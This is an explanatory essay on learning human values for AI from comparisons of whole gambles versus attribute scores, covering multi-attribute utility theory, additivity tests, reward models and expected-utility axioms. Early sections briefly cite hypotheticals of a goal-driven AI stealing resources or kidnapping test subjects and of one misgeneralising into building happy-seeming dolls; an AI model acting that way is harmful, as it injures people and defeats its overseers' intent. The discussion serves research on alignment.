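# Learning human values for AI from comparisons of whole uncertain options

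## Judging whole options and scoring their parts

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer, from what people say or do, what an AI system should pursue. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gave an early account of why writing the goal down directly tends to fail. A powerful system whose only goal was to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the goal rules these things out. Soares compared the difficulty to that of recognising a cat in a video, where nobody can write out a formal criterion but programmers can train a program on labelled examples. He suggested that a system might likewise learn to rate outcomes from examples that people had labelled, but left open what format the examples should take.

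A researcher can ask a person to score each feature of an option separately, and then combine the scores. Or the researcher can ask which of two complete options is better, given the risks of each. The answer to the comparison is harder to interpret, even though the question looks simpler, because a preference alone doesn't show the person's reasons or how they would judge any other pair.

### A clinic and its patient

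An AI system that schedules appointments for a clinic might have to learn a patient's values. Two things matter to this patient, whether the health benefit of her treatment is high (H) or low (L) and whether her wait is short (S) or long (L). An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, with no uncertainty left, and the features of it that matter to the person judging are its attributes. The two attributes here give four outcomes, HS, HL, LS and LL. The first letter stands for the benefit and the second for the wait, so HL is a high benefit after a long wait. Real outcomes contain much more than this, but problems arise even with these four.

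The system can rarely guarantee an outcome. If it books the patient with a busy specialist, she might have a 70% chance of HS and a 30% chance of LL. This booking is a gamble (also called a lottery or prospect), an option that yields different outcomes with given probabilities. "Option" is the broadest term, covering anything a person might have to choose, whether a sure outcome, a gamble, a course of behaviour or a rule for deciding many cases.

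Suppose the clinic asks the patient whether she would rather have that booking or HL for certain. If she picks HL without scoring anything, she has made a holistic judgement, which means she has judged the option as a whole. The clinic could instead have asked her to rate each level of benefit and each length of wait out of ten, and to say how heavily each attribute should count, and then calculated a total itself. A decomposition is a rule that computes the value of a whole from separate values of its parts.

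It matters that the options include their risks. If patients are offered HS or LL for certain, they all choose HS, and the clinic learns nothing. If they are offered HL or LS for certain, their choices will differ, but each answer shows only which option is better (ordinal information), not how large one difference is relative to another (cardinal information). *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) illustrates this with an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one. A doctor who treats at a probability of 10% evidently regards a missed heart attack as far worse than a needless treatment, while one who waits until 50% regards the two mistakes as equally bad. If tests settled every diagnosis beforehand, both doctors would make the same decisions, and Laidlaw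 and Russell proved that no number of observed decisions could then reveal the trade-off. They used observed decisions rather than questions partly because people may find it hard to evaluate a risk that is only described to them. The same concern applies to any method that asks people to judge gambles on paper.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers already commonly use comparisons of whole responses to train language models on human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's output. Training adjusts the scores until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. It uses a choice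 model, a formula that links hidden values to the probability of each answer (most often the Bradley-Terry model). Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, using the scores in place of human judgments and penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. In *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, even where annotators have also rated single responses, and complains that one number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

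Some researchers in the same field score attributes separately, using what they call rubrics. In the simplest version, described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge, typically another language model, scores each feature of a response, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a pairwise verdict collapses every criterion into one, so nobody can tell afterwards which aspects of a response were right or wrong. In one of their two data sets, each prompt has six criteria, two for mandatory constraints and four for quality, and the judge rules on each separately. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) keeps the comparison but asks for it one criterion at a time, arguing that these smaller questions get richer and more accurate answers than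 a single overall one.

Judging one criterion at a time can still be hard. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand, they agreed with the criterion verdicts of their reference judge, GPT-4o, about 91% of the time (counted by weight), and the disagreements clustered in softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. A more basic problem is that scores on separate criteria don't show how much each criterion should count, so somebody has to supply the weights separately. The clinic's patient may rate waiting times with perfect consistency and still not know how many points of waiting are worth one point of health. Choosing between HL and LS makes her apply that trade-off, whether or not she could state it.

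### Four ways to split value

The clinic could split an option's value by attribute, scoring the benefit and the wait separately and adding the scores. It could also split a gamble's value by possible outcome. This requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the patient's preferences. The gamble's value is then its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

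Value may also be split by time. If treatment lasts several months, the clinic might score each week and add up the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a model like this to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which behaviour they preferred. The learning algorithm assumed that a clip's appeal depended on the sum of a hidden reward at each step. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, such a sum can't reflect a preference about when in the clip something happens. The assumption that rewards add up over time has since become common. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it both in learning from human feedback and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed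 behaviour. Both methods treat people as roughly maximising a sum of rewards over a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions.

The last way to split an option is by case. A scheduling system serves many patients, and the clinic adopts a rule for all of them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes how researchers usually learn such rules, in settings that include allocating kidneys and deliveries to food banks. The researchers present one case at a time, ask which of two decisions the person would want in it, and fit a choice model to the answers. This works if preferences about one case are separable, meaning that they don't depend on what the rule does in other cases. Someone who wants no district of the city to bear more than its share of the long waits has a preference that isn't separable, because whether one patient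 should wait depends on who else is waiting.

A researcher may accept one of these splits and reject another. Christiano and colleagues added up rewards over time but used a neural network to compute the reward at each step, without requiring it to be a sum over features. Whether an option counts as "whole" also depends on the split. A person who compares two decisions about one patient judges the benefit and the wait together, but she judges only part of the clinic's rule.

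### Whole answers and split models

The way a researcher collects judgements doesn't determine how the researcher models them. Conjoint analysis, a survey technique that market researchers took over from mathematical psychology, collects judgements of whole options and models them as sums of scores for the options' parts. In *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources*, respondents read complete descriptions of hypothetical patients and ranked the patients by how urgently each should have treatment. The analysts then estimated a score, called a "part-worth", for every level of every attribute. *Important factors for public acceptance of the final disposal of contaminated soil*, a study of what to do with waste from the Fukushima nuclear accident, states the rule behind such estimates, which is that the total utility of a proposal is the sum of the partial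 utilities of its attributes, such as the distance to the disposal site and the way the authorities reach their decision.

The analysts, not the respondents, decided that the attributes add up. If the clinic's patient minds a long wait only when the benefit is low, her choices between whole options can show it, but a model that adds a fixed penalty for waiting cannot represent it. The model will fit a compromise penalty that is wrong for both levels of benefit.

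*The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* explains that health economists call a method "decompositional" when people evaluate entire health states and statisticians then work out what each attribute contributed. "Compositional" methods, such as direct rating, ask people about the parts. The terms are easy to misread because "decompositional" describes the analysis, while the questions are about whole options. Compositional methods are more common in some fields. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context*, a review of 19 applications, found only three that started from judgements of whole options. Developers of language models usually do start from such judgements.

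Their reward models also rely less on splitting responses into attributes. The typical reward model is a large network that reads an entire response and returns a number, without explicitly adding up scores for separate criteria. This approach still assumes that each response has a score, which Raheja and Pochhi count among the method's approximations because turning comparisons into individual scores discards information about how particular pairs relate. Xie and colleagues note that rubric totals can also be turned into comparisons, since the response with the higher total wins. The result looks like a holistic preference, although nobody judged either response as a whole.

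### Why the answers are never enough by themselves

Asking a patient to compare every pair of gambles would avoid such assumptions, but it would take too long. If the clinic's four outcomes can have probabilities only in steps of 10%, each gamble divides ten blocks of 10% among them. There are 286 ways to do this, counting the four sure outcomes, which gives 286 × 285 / 2 = 40,755 pairs. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per question on average. At that pace, one patient would need between 34 and 57 hours to compare every pair, and gambles are harder to take in than clips. Steps of 1% would give 176,851 gambles and more than 15 billion pairs.

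If any pattern of answers were possible, we would learn nothing about any other pair from knowing that the patient prefers the first gamble to the second. Even the claim that she must welcome a shift of 10% from LL to HS, whatever the rest of the gamble, is an assumption about how her preferences are related. Assuming that she ranks all 286 gambles consistently, with no ties or cycles, helps a good deal, but there are so many possible rankings that no scheme of two-way questions can guarantee finding hers in fewer than 1,927 answers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) addresses the same problem, that only a negligible fraction of the possible comparisons can be collected, by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features.

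De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it, so an AI system would have to predict it from other evidence. Statistics from large populations can predict taste in music. He argues that they work less well when a person's circumstances are peculiar to her, and that they provide no basis for prediction when an outcome has no precedent. He proposes assuming that people value most things as means to other things. If someone wants to avoid the flu and believes that vaccination prevents it, a system can then infer that she will value the vaccination. This is a promising source of predictions, but it adds another structural assumption and requires a correct account of the person's beliefs.

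Any system that generalises relies on some such assumption, stated or not. Soares gave the example of a training set in which every label is correct, with high ratings for happy people and low ratings for suffering people. The simplest pattern that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming their happiness are valuable, and a system that learned this pattern might build animatronic dolls.

Expected utility is the assumption with the longest history, and it is a very strong one in the clinic. If the utility of the best outcome, HS, is set at 1 and that of the worst, LL, at 0, only the utilities of HL and LS are unknown. Those two numbers determine the patient's preference in all 40,755 pairs. For example, if she prefers HL for certain to an even chance of HS or LL, the utility of HL must be above one half. The assumption then implies that she prefers a gamble with a 20% chance of HL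 and an 80% chance of LS to one with a 10% chance of HS, a 10% chance of LL and an 80% chance of LS, even though nobody has asked her about either gamble. If she prefers the second gamble instead, no values of the two utilities fit both answers.

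## Splitting value by attribute

The simplest way to split value by attribute is to take a weighted sum of attribute scores. Suppose the clinic gives the benefit a weight of 0.6 and the wait a weight of 0.4, and scores the better level of each as 1 and the worse level as 0. Then HS is worth 1, HL 0.6, LS 0.4 and LL 0. This kind of value is additive, so a short wait adds 0.4 however much the treatment helps.

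Multi-attribute utility theory identifies which preferences such a formula can represent and what to use for the rest. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, trace the field to the 1960s and explain why analysts wanted these formulas. Most people can compare two computers that differ only in brand, but they struggle when the processor, screen, memory and price differ as well. With a valid formula, an analyst can ask about simple comparisons and use the answers to calculate the person's preferences in harder ones. The theory includes tests of whether the formula is valid for a given person's preferences.

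### What must not depend on what

Preferential independence holds when a person's preference between sure outcomes that differ in some attributes doesn't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are held fixed. The clinic's patient meets this condition for waiting if she prefers the short wait at both levels of benefit.

With three or more attributes, the condition must also hold for groups of attributes, and people can break it without noticing. von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, found an example in their own preferences about where to live. They always liked a farm better than a city apartment, and a 20-minute journey to work better than an hour's drive, if nothing else differed. They preferred the farm with the long drive to the apartment with the short one if there was fast public transport nearby, but otherwise preferred the apartment.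 Adding up fixed scores for each attribute can't produce both rankings, because the transport would add the same amount to each home's total.

When there is no risk, preferential independence and some technical conditions are enough for additive scores. With only two attributes, the theory needs a somewhat stronger condition. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, expected additive scores to suit most decisions without risk if the analyst defined the attributes sensibly. For instance, an analyst can't add separate values for left shoes and right shoes, because one is of little use without the other, but may be able to add the value of pairs of shoes to the values of other goods.

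Utility independence extends the condition to gambles, so a person's preferences between gambles over one attribute must not depend on the level at which the other attribute is fixed. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer imagine someone choosing between $15 for certain and an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. She might take the gamble if she is also sure to receive a colour television, but might take the $15 if she isn't, because the loss would hurt more. She prefers more money in both cases, so preferential independence holds, but utility independence fails.

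If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have this form:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ score the two attributes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The constant k₁ is the utility of an outcome that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. The constant k makes the utility of the best outcome equal 1 and measures how the attributes interact.

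If the patient ranks gambles over the wait the same way at every level of benefit, her utilities for the wait at one level must be a stretched and shifted copy of her utilities at any other. The same holds for gambles over the benefit when the wait is fixed. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that both can be true only if the stretching factor is one plus a constant times the other attribute's utility. That constant is k, and it produces the last term of the formula.

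Decision theorists call this form multiplicative because, when k isn't zero, it can be written as a product: 1 + ku = (1 + k·k₁·u₁)(1 + k·k₂·u₂). When k is negative, the attributes are substitutes, so improving one matters less if the other is already good. When k is positive, they are complements, like left and right shoes.

When k is zero, the last term disappears and utility is additive. Additive independence, which the older literature also calls marginality, guarantees this. It requires the person to care only about the chances of getting each level of each attribute, not about which levels come together.

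### A test with two gambles

The clinic can test additive independence by asking the patient which of two gambles she prefers, if either. Gamble G1 gives her either a high benefit with a short wait or a low benefit with a long wait, at even odds. Gamble G2 gives her either a high benefit with a long wait or a low benefit with a short wait, also at even odds. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a high benefit and a 50% chance of a short wait, but she gets both or neither in G1 and exactly one in G2. If value is additive, the expected utility of each gamble is half the sum of the same four scores, one for each benefit level and each wait, so she must be indifferent.

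Suppose her utilities are 1 for HS, 0.7 for HL, 0.5 for LS and 0 for LL. G1 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and G2 is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. She prefers G2 because it rules out a double failure, even though it also rules out a double success. A short wait adds 0.5 to her utility when the benefit is low but only 0.3 when it is high. In the multiplicative formula, 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.35k must equal 1, so k is about −0.57. The utility of G1 minus that of G2 is half of k·k₁·k₂, or −0.1, so the test measures the interaction directly.

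The table compares her utilities with those of the additive model that comes closest to them (by least squares).

| Option | Patient's utility | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| HS | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| HL | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| LS | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| LL | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| G1 (HS or LL) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| G2 (HL or LS) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The fit is excellent by most standards. It ranks the four outcomes correctly, misses each by only 0.05, and accounts for 98% of the variation among them. But it gives a short wait the same value, 0.4, at both levels of benefit, so it values both gambles at 0.55 and fails to capture the patient's wish to avoid a double failure. Asking her more questions wouldn't fix this, because every additive function gives the two gambles equal value.

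The error affects bookings. If the clinic could raise the chance of HS in the all-or-nothing gamble, a system with the additive model would switch from G2 to that gamble as soon as the chance rose above 50%, but the patient would want a chance of at least 60% before switching.

Only the assumption of additivity has failed. The patient still maximises expected utility, since her preference for G2 follows from weighting her four utilities by their probabilities. Expected utility requires her to treat the possible outcomes of a gamble separately, but not the attributes of a single outcome.

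Fischer gives another example, a choice between two coin flips. The first gives either $5,000 and a new Volvo or $10 and a rusty hubcap. The second gives either $5,000 and the hubcap or $10 and the Volvo. An additive utility function makes the two equally good, but most of the people in his "casual survey" preferred the second because it always included something valuable. With shoes, the preference would go the other way, since anyone who needs shoes would rather have an even chance of a pair than be certain of a single shoe.

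If an analyst has already established utility independence in both directions, one indifference between gambles like G1 and G2 is enough to conclude that k is zero, provided the gambles use levels whose differences matter to the person. To check additive independence directly, Abdellaoui and Gonzales advise repeating the test with three or four levels of each attribute. To check utility independence, they suggest asking which sure level of one attribute is as good as an even gamble over it, then seeing whether the answer changes when the level of the other attribute changes.

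In the clinic, the multiplicative form can fit any utilities that reward a higher benefit and a shorter wait. With more levels or more attributes, it can no longer fit every such set of utilities. Six pass-or-fail criteria produce 64 possible outcomes, and setting the best at 1 and the worst at 0 leaves 62 utilities to learn. An additive model has only five independent numbers, and a multiplicative model has six. Intermediate models have separate coefficients for particular pairs and larger groups of attributes, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the standard advice for four or more attributes is to consider only the additive and multiplicative forms. In the multiplicative form, a single k describes every interaction, so the attributes can't be substitutes in one pair and complements in another.

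### Why sure outcomes can't settle the matter

The patient ranks the sure outcomes, from best to worst, as HS, HL, LS and LL. An additive score that gives two points for a high benefit and one for a short wait reproduces this ranking, with totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An analyst who asked only about sure outcomes would therefore find no evidence against additivity.

Choices between sure outcomes show only how a person ranks them, and transforming an additive score can preserve that ranking without keeping the score additive. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer give the example of a person whose utility is the logarithm of an additive score. An additive model fits her choices between sure outcomes but not her choices between gambles. If an additive model fits a person's choices between gambles, however, it also fits their choices between sure outcomes.

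This suggests a compromise, which Fischer tested. The analyst first builds an additive score from questions without risk, then asks about a few gambles to learn how to convert the score into utility. For the clinic's patient, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The questions about trade-offs stay simple, and the result can still represent her preference for G2.

### What people chose in experiments

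Fischer ran two small experiments. In the first, five students judged hypothetical compact cars described by three or nine attributes, such as fuel economy and acceleration. They rated each car as a whole out of 100, valued its difference from a standard car in dollars, and gave the lowest chance of getting the best car rather than the worst that they would accept in exchange for it. They then judged the attributes separately, and Fischer built three additive models from their answers. For the nine-attribute cars, median correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 between the additive models and from 0.84 to 0.95 between the three kinds of whole-car judgement. Splitting the task seemed to remove some noise, though Fischer saw no such advantage in rank order alone.

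The second experiment tested additivity. Ten engineering and business students judged 27 job offers, which combined three salaries, three cities and three types of work. They did two tasks, in either order. In one, they rated the offers. In the other, they could accept an offer or refuse it for a gamble between the best job and the worst, and they stated the chance of the best job that would make them indifferent. Additive effects accounted for 99.2% of the systematic variation in the ratings and 98.8% of that in the risky judgements. Fischer was surprised, because he had expected clear departures from additivity under risk, and he warned that real jobs might produce a different result. Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, again reported that holistic and decomposed methods produced very similar utilities for jobs with three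 attributes, with and without risk.

These percentages are weaker evidence for additivity than they look. The additive model of the clinic's patient accounts for 98% of the variation in her utilities but misses a preference worth a tenth of the whole scale. The percentages in the job experiment also describe the pattern the students shared, so interactions that ran in opposite directions for different students could cancel out. A direct test of additivity needs pairs like G1 and G2.

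Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, used such pairs. He asked 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California to choose between coin flips for gasoline and ground beef, and afterwards let them play some of the gambles for real. Each person answered 45 questions in each of two sessions. One question compared a gamble that paid 16 gallons of gasoline on heads and 10 pounds of beef on tails with a gamble that paid nothing on heads and both prizes on tails. Additivity requires indifference between the two, but people preferred the first, more balanced gamble in 81% of the 36 answers and were indifferent in only 8%.

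The details support the explanation that people were avoiding a double failure. When the worse side of the coin still paid five pounds of beef, the share who preferred the balanced gamble fell to 59%. When both sides paid the same amount of beef, so the two gambles were equivalent, nearly everyone was indifferent, which suggests that they understood the questions. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave cash values for the gambles that followed the expected pattern, so the effect did not come from just a few people.

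Von Winterfeldt also found that this preference seemed unrelated to people's willingness to take risks with gasoline or beef alone, and to how they valued sure combinations of the two. An analyst therefore couldn't have predicted it from simpler questions. In his earlier experiment with apartments, people's preferences among sure options had also been additive, while their preferences among gambles had systematically violated additivity. Even so, additive models predicted their general preferences well.

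His experiment also revealed a problem with the method. For some questions, participants first had to name a sure amount of gasoline that was as good as an even chance of 16 gallons or nothing. Later they compared the same two options with beef added. They preferred the option with the sure amount in 67% of answers and the one with the gamble in 11%, regardless of the beef. Von Winterfeldt could not tell whether they had named the wrong amount or changed their minds afterwards. None of the standard models explains this bias, and it casts doubt on any procedure that builds utilities from stated points of indifference. The bias did not affect the balanced pairs, because participants did not have to name an amount for them.

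A later experiment shows how hard it is to predict judgements of risky options from judgements of sure ones. In *Multiattribute Judgments Under Uncertainty*, Basu and Hastak (1989) had 56 students rank and rate apartments that differed in distance from classes, floor space and heating bill, and estimated additive scores from these judgements of whole apartments. They then used the scores to predict how the students would rate nine apartments with uncertain heating bills, once by calculating expected utility and once by using the average bill. For the 39 students with suitable data, both sets of predictions had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the students' own ratings, so accounting for the uncertainty didn't improve the predictions. One possible reason is that scores estimated from sure options may not reflect a person's attitude to risk. Only the heating bill was uncertain, so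 the experiment couldn't show whether students cared about two attributes going wrong together.

### How far errors in the formula matter

Many analysts defended additive models as good enough even where they were not strictly correct. Fischer tested this with 1,000 randomly generated options. When the true value included products of pairs of attributes, an additive model correlated with it at 0.96 or better. When it included the product of all the attributes, the correlation fell to 0.68 for six attributes and 0.48 for nine. An additive approximation is therefore safe when interactions are limited, but it is poor when high value requires all the attributes to be good at once.

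Moderate errors in the weights are less dangerous. In the same study, Fischer compared a model that gave the most important attribute 81 times the weight of the least important with one that gave it only 9 times the weight. The two models' totals correlated at about 0.97. Giving every attribute the same weight reduced the correlation with the first model to about 0.75.

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, found much the same with real judges. Seventy participants assessed college applicants by their verbal and quantitative test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. The study set the weights in five ways: statistical analysis of the participants' holistic judgements, explicit trade-offs, repeated comparisons of the attributes' importance, division of 100 points among the attributes, and equal weights. Each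 participant then compared 20 pairs of applicants. The methods produced systematically different weights but on average predicted the comparisons about equally well, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse.

So collecting holistic judgements brought no great advantage in that experiment. But all five methods put their weights into an additive formula, which discards any interactions between attributes in the judgements, so those interactions could not improve the predictions. The experiment compared ways of finding weights and gave little evidence about whether a weighted sum was the right model.

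Splitting the task seems to make people more consistent. In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) had two groups evaluate options without risk, and repeated the questions to see how much the answers changed. The options had three attributes for one group and five for the other. In both groups, the values calculated from the parts had significantly less random error than the values people gave to whole options.

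There is a simple statistical reason to expect this. If four equally weighted scores each have an independent error of 10 points, the errors partly cancel and the weighted total has an error of only 5 points (ignoring any error in the weights). The error from a missing interaction doesn't cancel, so the additive model of the clinic's patient would be wrong about G1 and G2 even if she scored every attribute perfectly. The clinic therefore has to choose between comparisons of whole options, which are noisier, and attribute scores, which are steadier but answer a slightly different question. Repeating questions reduces the noise but doesn't correct the error from the missing interaction.

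### What agreement between methods can prove

Nearly all of these experiments judge a method by whether it agrees with another method, because nobody knows the participants' true values. Psychologists call this convergent validation. Fischer contrasts it with external validation, which is possible when attributes matter only as predictors of something measurable. For example, an investor may care about dividends and earnings only because they predict returns, so the investor's judgements can be checked against the actual returns. There is no such check for how much a patient ought to mind waiting. Fischer cites two studies with an external criterion of some kind, and in both the decomposed judgements were slightly better than the holistic ones.

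A high correlation still shows that the methods are measuring something stable, because a person's ratings, dollar values and probabilities wouldn't agree if her answers were mostly random. But methods can agree without measuring the right thing. The three models in Fischer's car experiment were all additive, so they would have agreed with one another even if the attributes interacted strongly in every student's preferences. Two methods can also leave out the same thing. If the clinic forgets to mention that the specialist is far away, the patient will ignore the journey both when she scores the parts and when she compares whole bookings.

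Disagreement is ambiguous as well, since a holistic judgement may depart from a weighted sum because of an interaction or because the person was careless. Asking for the same judgement twice helps to separate the two. In Fischer's job experiment, the students' risky judgements of the same offer differed by 9 points out of 100 on average when he asked again. Two of his three models came as close to the original judgements as the repeated judgements did, so there was hardly any error left to explain. If the judgements had differed from the models by more than that, and always in favour of the same combinations of attributes, carelessness would have been a poor explanation.

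### Attribute scores in current AI systems

Today's rubrics use the additive model again, and their weighted totals rely on the same assumptions as the clinic's. Suppose a rubric like the one Xie and colleagues used has two mandatory constraints, worth 0.3 each, and four quality criteria, worth 0.1 each. A response that breaks one constraint but is otherwise perfect scores 0.7, the same as a response that respects both constraints but meets only one quality criterion. But anyone who considers the constraints mandatory will reject the first response and accept the second.

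The designer can correct this ranking by giving each constraint more weight than all four quality criteria together. These weights then determine which of two finished responses is better. Because training aims at a high average score, they also determine which risks the model should take, and a correct ranking of responses is no evidence that the weights are right for that purpose.

Other researchers keep the whole comparison as their data and split only the model. Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build on the observation that people simplify information, often with rules of thumb. In their models, a person first processes each feature and compares it across the two options, and then a fixed rule, such as the Bradley-Terry model, combines the results. When they fitted these models to people's choices in a kidney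 allocation task, the predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier models, and a reader could see how each feature entered the decision. This kind of model can represent unusual treatment of a single feature, such as ignoring small differences in age. If the final step only adds up the features, though, the model can't represent an interaction like the patient's unless the researcher adds one.

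The case for scoring attributes separately is strongest when options are complex. Fischer reviewed evidence that people who judge complex options as a whole attend to only a few attributes and become less reliable as attributes are added. Separate scores also let specialists judge what they know best, and they show where two people disagree. A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can check the score for length, whereas an overall verdict doesn't show which attribute is responsible. Asking for separate comparisons on each criterion, as one team did for driving, has some of the same advantages.

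Whole judgements are better at catching what the designer left out. An annotator who reads two complete answers can react to a condescending tone even if no criterion mentions tone, and can decide that a minor omission is serious in combination with another one. This advantage depends on showing people the actual options and on having a model that can use the information. People who see only a summary with four attributes, as in most of the experiments above, can reveal interactions among those four but nothing about a fifth. And a person whose priorities conflict may find it no easier to judge the whole than to weight the attributes.

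The G1/G2 test also applies to language models, because a model's behaviour across many prompts is a gamble over responses. Suppose two models are each accurate on 90% of prompts and complete on 90%. The first always fails on both criteria together, so 90% of its answers are accurate and complete, and 10% are neither. The second never fails on both at once, so 80% of its answers are accurate and complete, and 20% have one fault. An additive rubric gives the two models the same average score. Someone who has no use for an answer with any fault would choose the first model, while someone who would accept one fault but not two would choose the second.

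## What comparisons of gambles reveal if people maximise expected utility

The clinic's patient has utilities of 1 for HS, 0.7 for HL, 0.5 for LS and 0 for LL. We can work out these numbers entirely from her choices between gambles, provided the choices follow certain rules. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out these rules in the 1940s and proved that if a person's preferences obey them, there are utilities for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

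### The four axioms

Let A, B and C be any gambles, where a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. A ≽ B means the person likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means she is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the axioms as follows.

- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She can compare any two gambles.
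- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: for any C and any p between 0 and 1 (but not equal to either), A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing both gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse gamble is exactly as good as the one in between.

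Independence is the most important of the axioms here. In the first section, the patient preferred HL to an even chance of HS or LL, and independence implied that she would have the same preference if each option had a 20% chance and LS had the other 80%. The argument for the axiom is that the 80% chance of LS is the same whichever gamble she picks, so only the remaining 20% should matter, and there she faces her original choice. Bowling and colleagues note that the axiom at first made people sceptical of the whole theory, and people do violate it in real choices, as the next section describes.

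The other axioms are also substantive assumptions. Under completeness, being indifferent between two gambles means judging them equally good, which is different from having no view. Some versions of the theory drop this axiom. Continuity rules out a patient who thinks LL so terrible that she would refuse any risk of it, however small, in return for a shorter wait.

### From the axioms to a number for each outcome

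The proof turns every gamble into one whose only possible outcomes are the best and the worst. Assume that the patient strictly prefers HS to LL, and that HL and LS rank somewhere between them.

If one gamble gives a 60% chance of HS and another gives a 50% chance, with LL otherwise, we can line them up so that both give HS in the same 50% of cases and LL in the same 40%. They differ only in the remaining 10%, where the first gives HS and the second gives LL. By independence, she must rank the gambles as she ranks HS and LL, so she prefers the first. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities, so she always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome.

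Continuity then supplies a probability u(x) for each outcome x such that

x ~ u(x)·HS + (1 − u(x))·LL.

Only one such probability exists, because any higher chance of HS would make the gamble better than x and any lower chance would make it worse. This probability is the utility of x. For HL it is 0.7, so the patient is indifferent between HL for certain and the specialist's booking from the first section, which gives a 70% chance of HS and a 30% chance of LL.

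The last step is substitution. Suppose a gamble gives her HS with probability 0.2, HL with 0.4, LS with 0.3 and LL with 0.1. By independence, she doesn't mind if we replace HL with the equally good gamble between HS and LL, since the rest stays the same. We can then replace LS in the same way. By transitivity, the final gamble is as good as the first, and it contains only HS and LL. Its overall chance of HS is

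0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63,

which is the expected utility of the original gamble. Every gamble reduces to a chance of HS in this way, and she prefers whichever has the higher chance. The theorem also holds in reverse, because anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility obeys all four axioms.

The proof assumes that she cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, so a 40% chance of a 70% chance of HS is the same to her as a 28% chance. The notation hides this assumption because it describes a gamble only by its outcomes and their probabilities.

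The proof splits a gamble into its possible outcomes, but it never splits an outcome into attributes. HL is only a label for something that the patient can compare with other things. The drawback is that every outcome needs its own utility, which is why the six pass-or-fail criteria in the previous section left so many utilities to find.

### What the numbers mean

Setting HS at 1 and LL at 0 was a convention. If u represents the patient's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. For example, multiplying her utilities by 50 and adding 10 gives 60, 45, 35 and 10, and every gamble keeps its rank. Only this kind of change, called a positive affine transformation, preserves her preferences over gambles. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 0.49, 0.25 and 0, which keeps the four sure outcomes in order but reverses her preference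 for HL over an even chance of HS or LL.

The ratio of two utilities therefore doesn't tell us how many times better one outcome is than another. HS has twice the utility of LS on one scale (1 and 0.5) but not on the other (60 and 35). We also can't use the numbers to tell whether one patient cares more than another, because each patient's scale has its own zero and unit. But ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The step from LL to HL is 7/3 times the step from HL to HS on both scales.

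Bowling and colleagues show how to express such ratios as preferences. A beats B by the same amount as C beats D exactly when the person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. The test with G1 and G2 compared, in this way, what a short wait adds at the high benefit (HS over HL) with what it adds at the low one (LS over LL).

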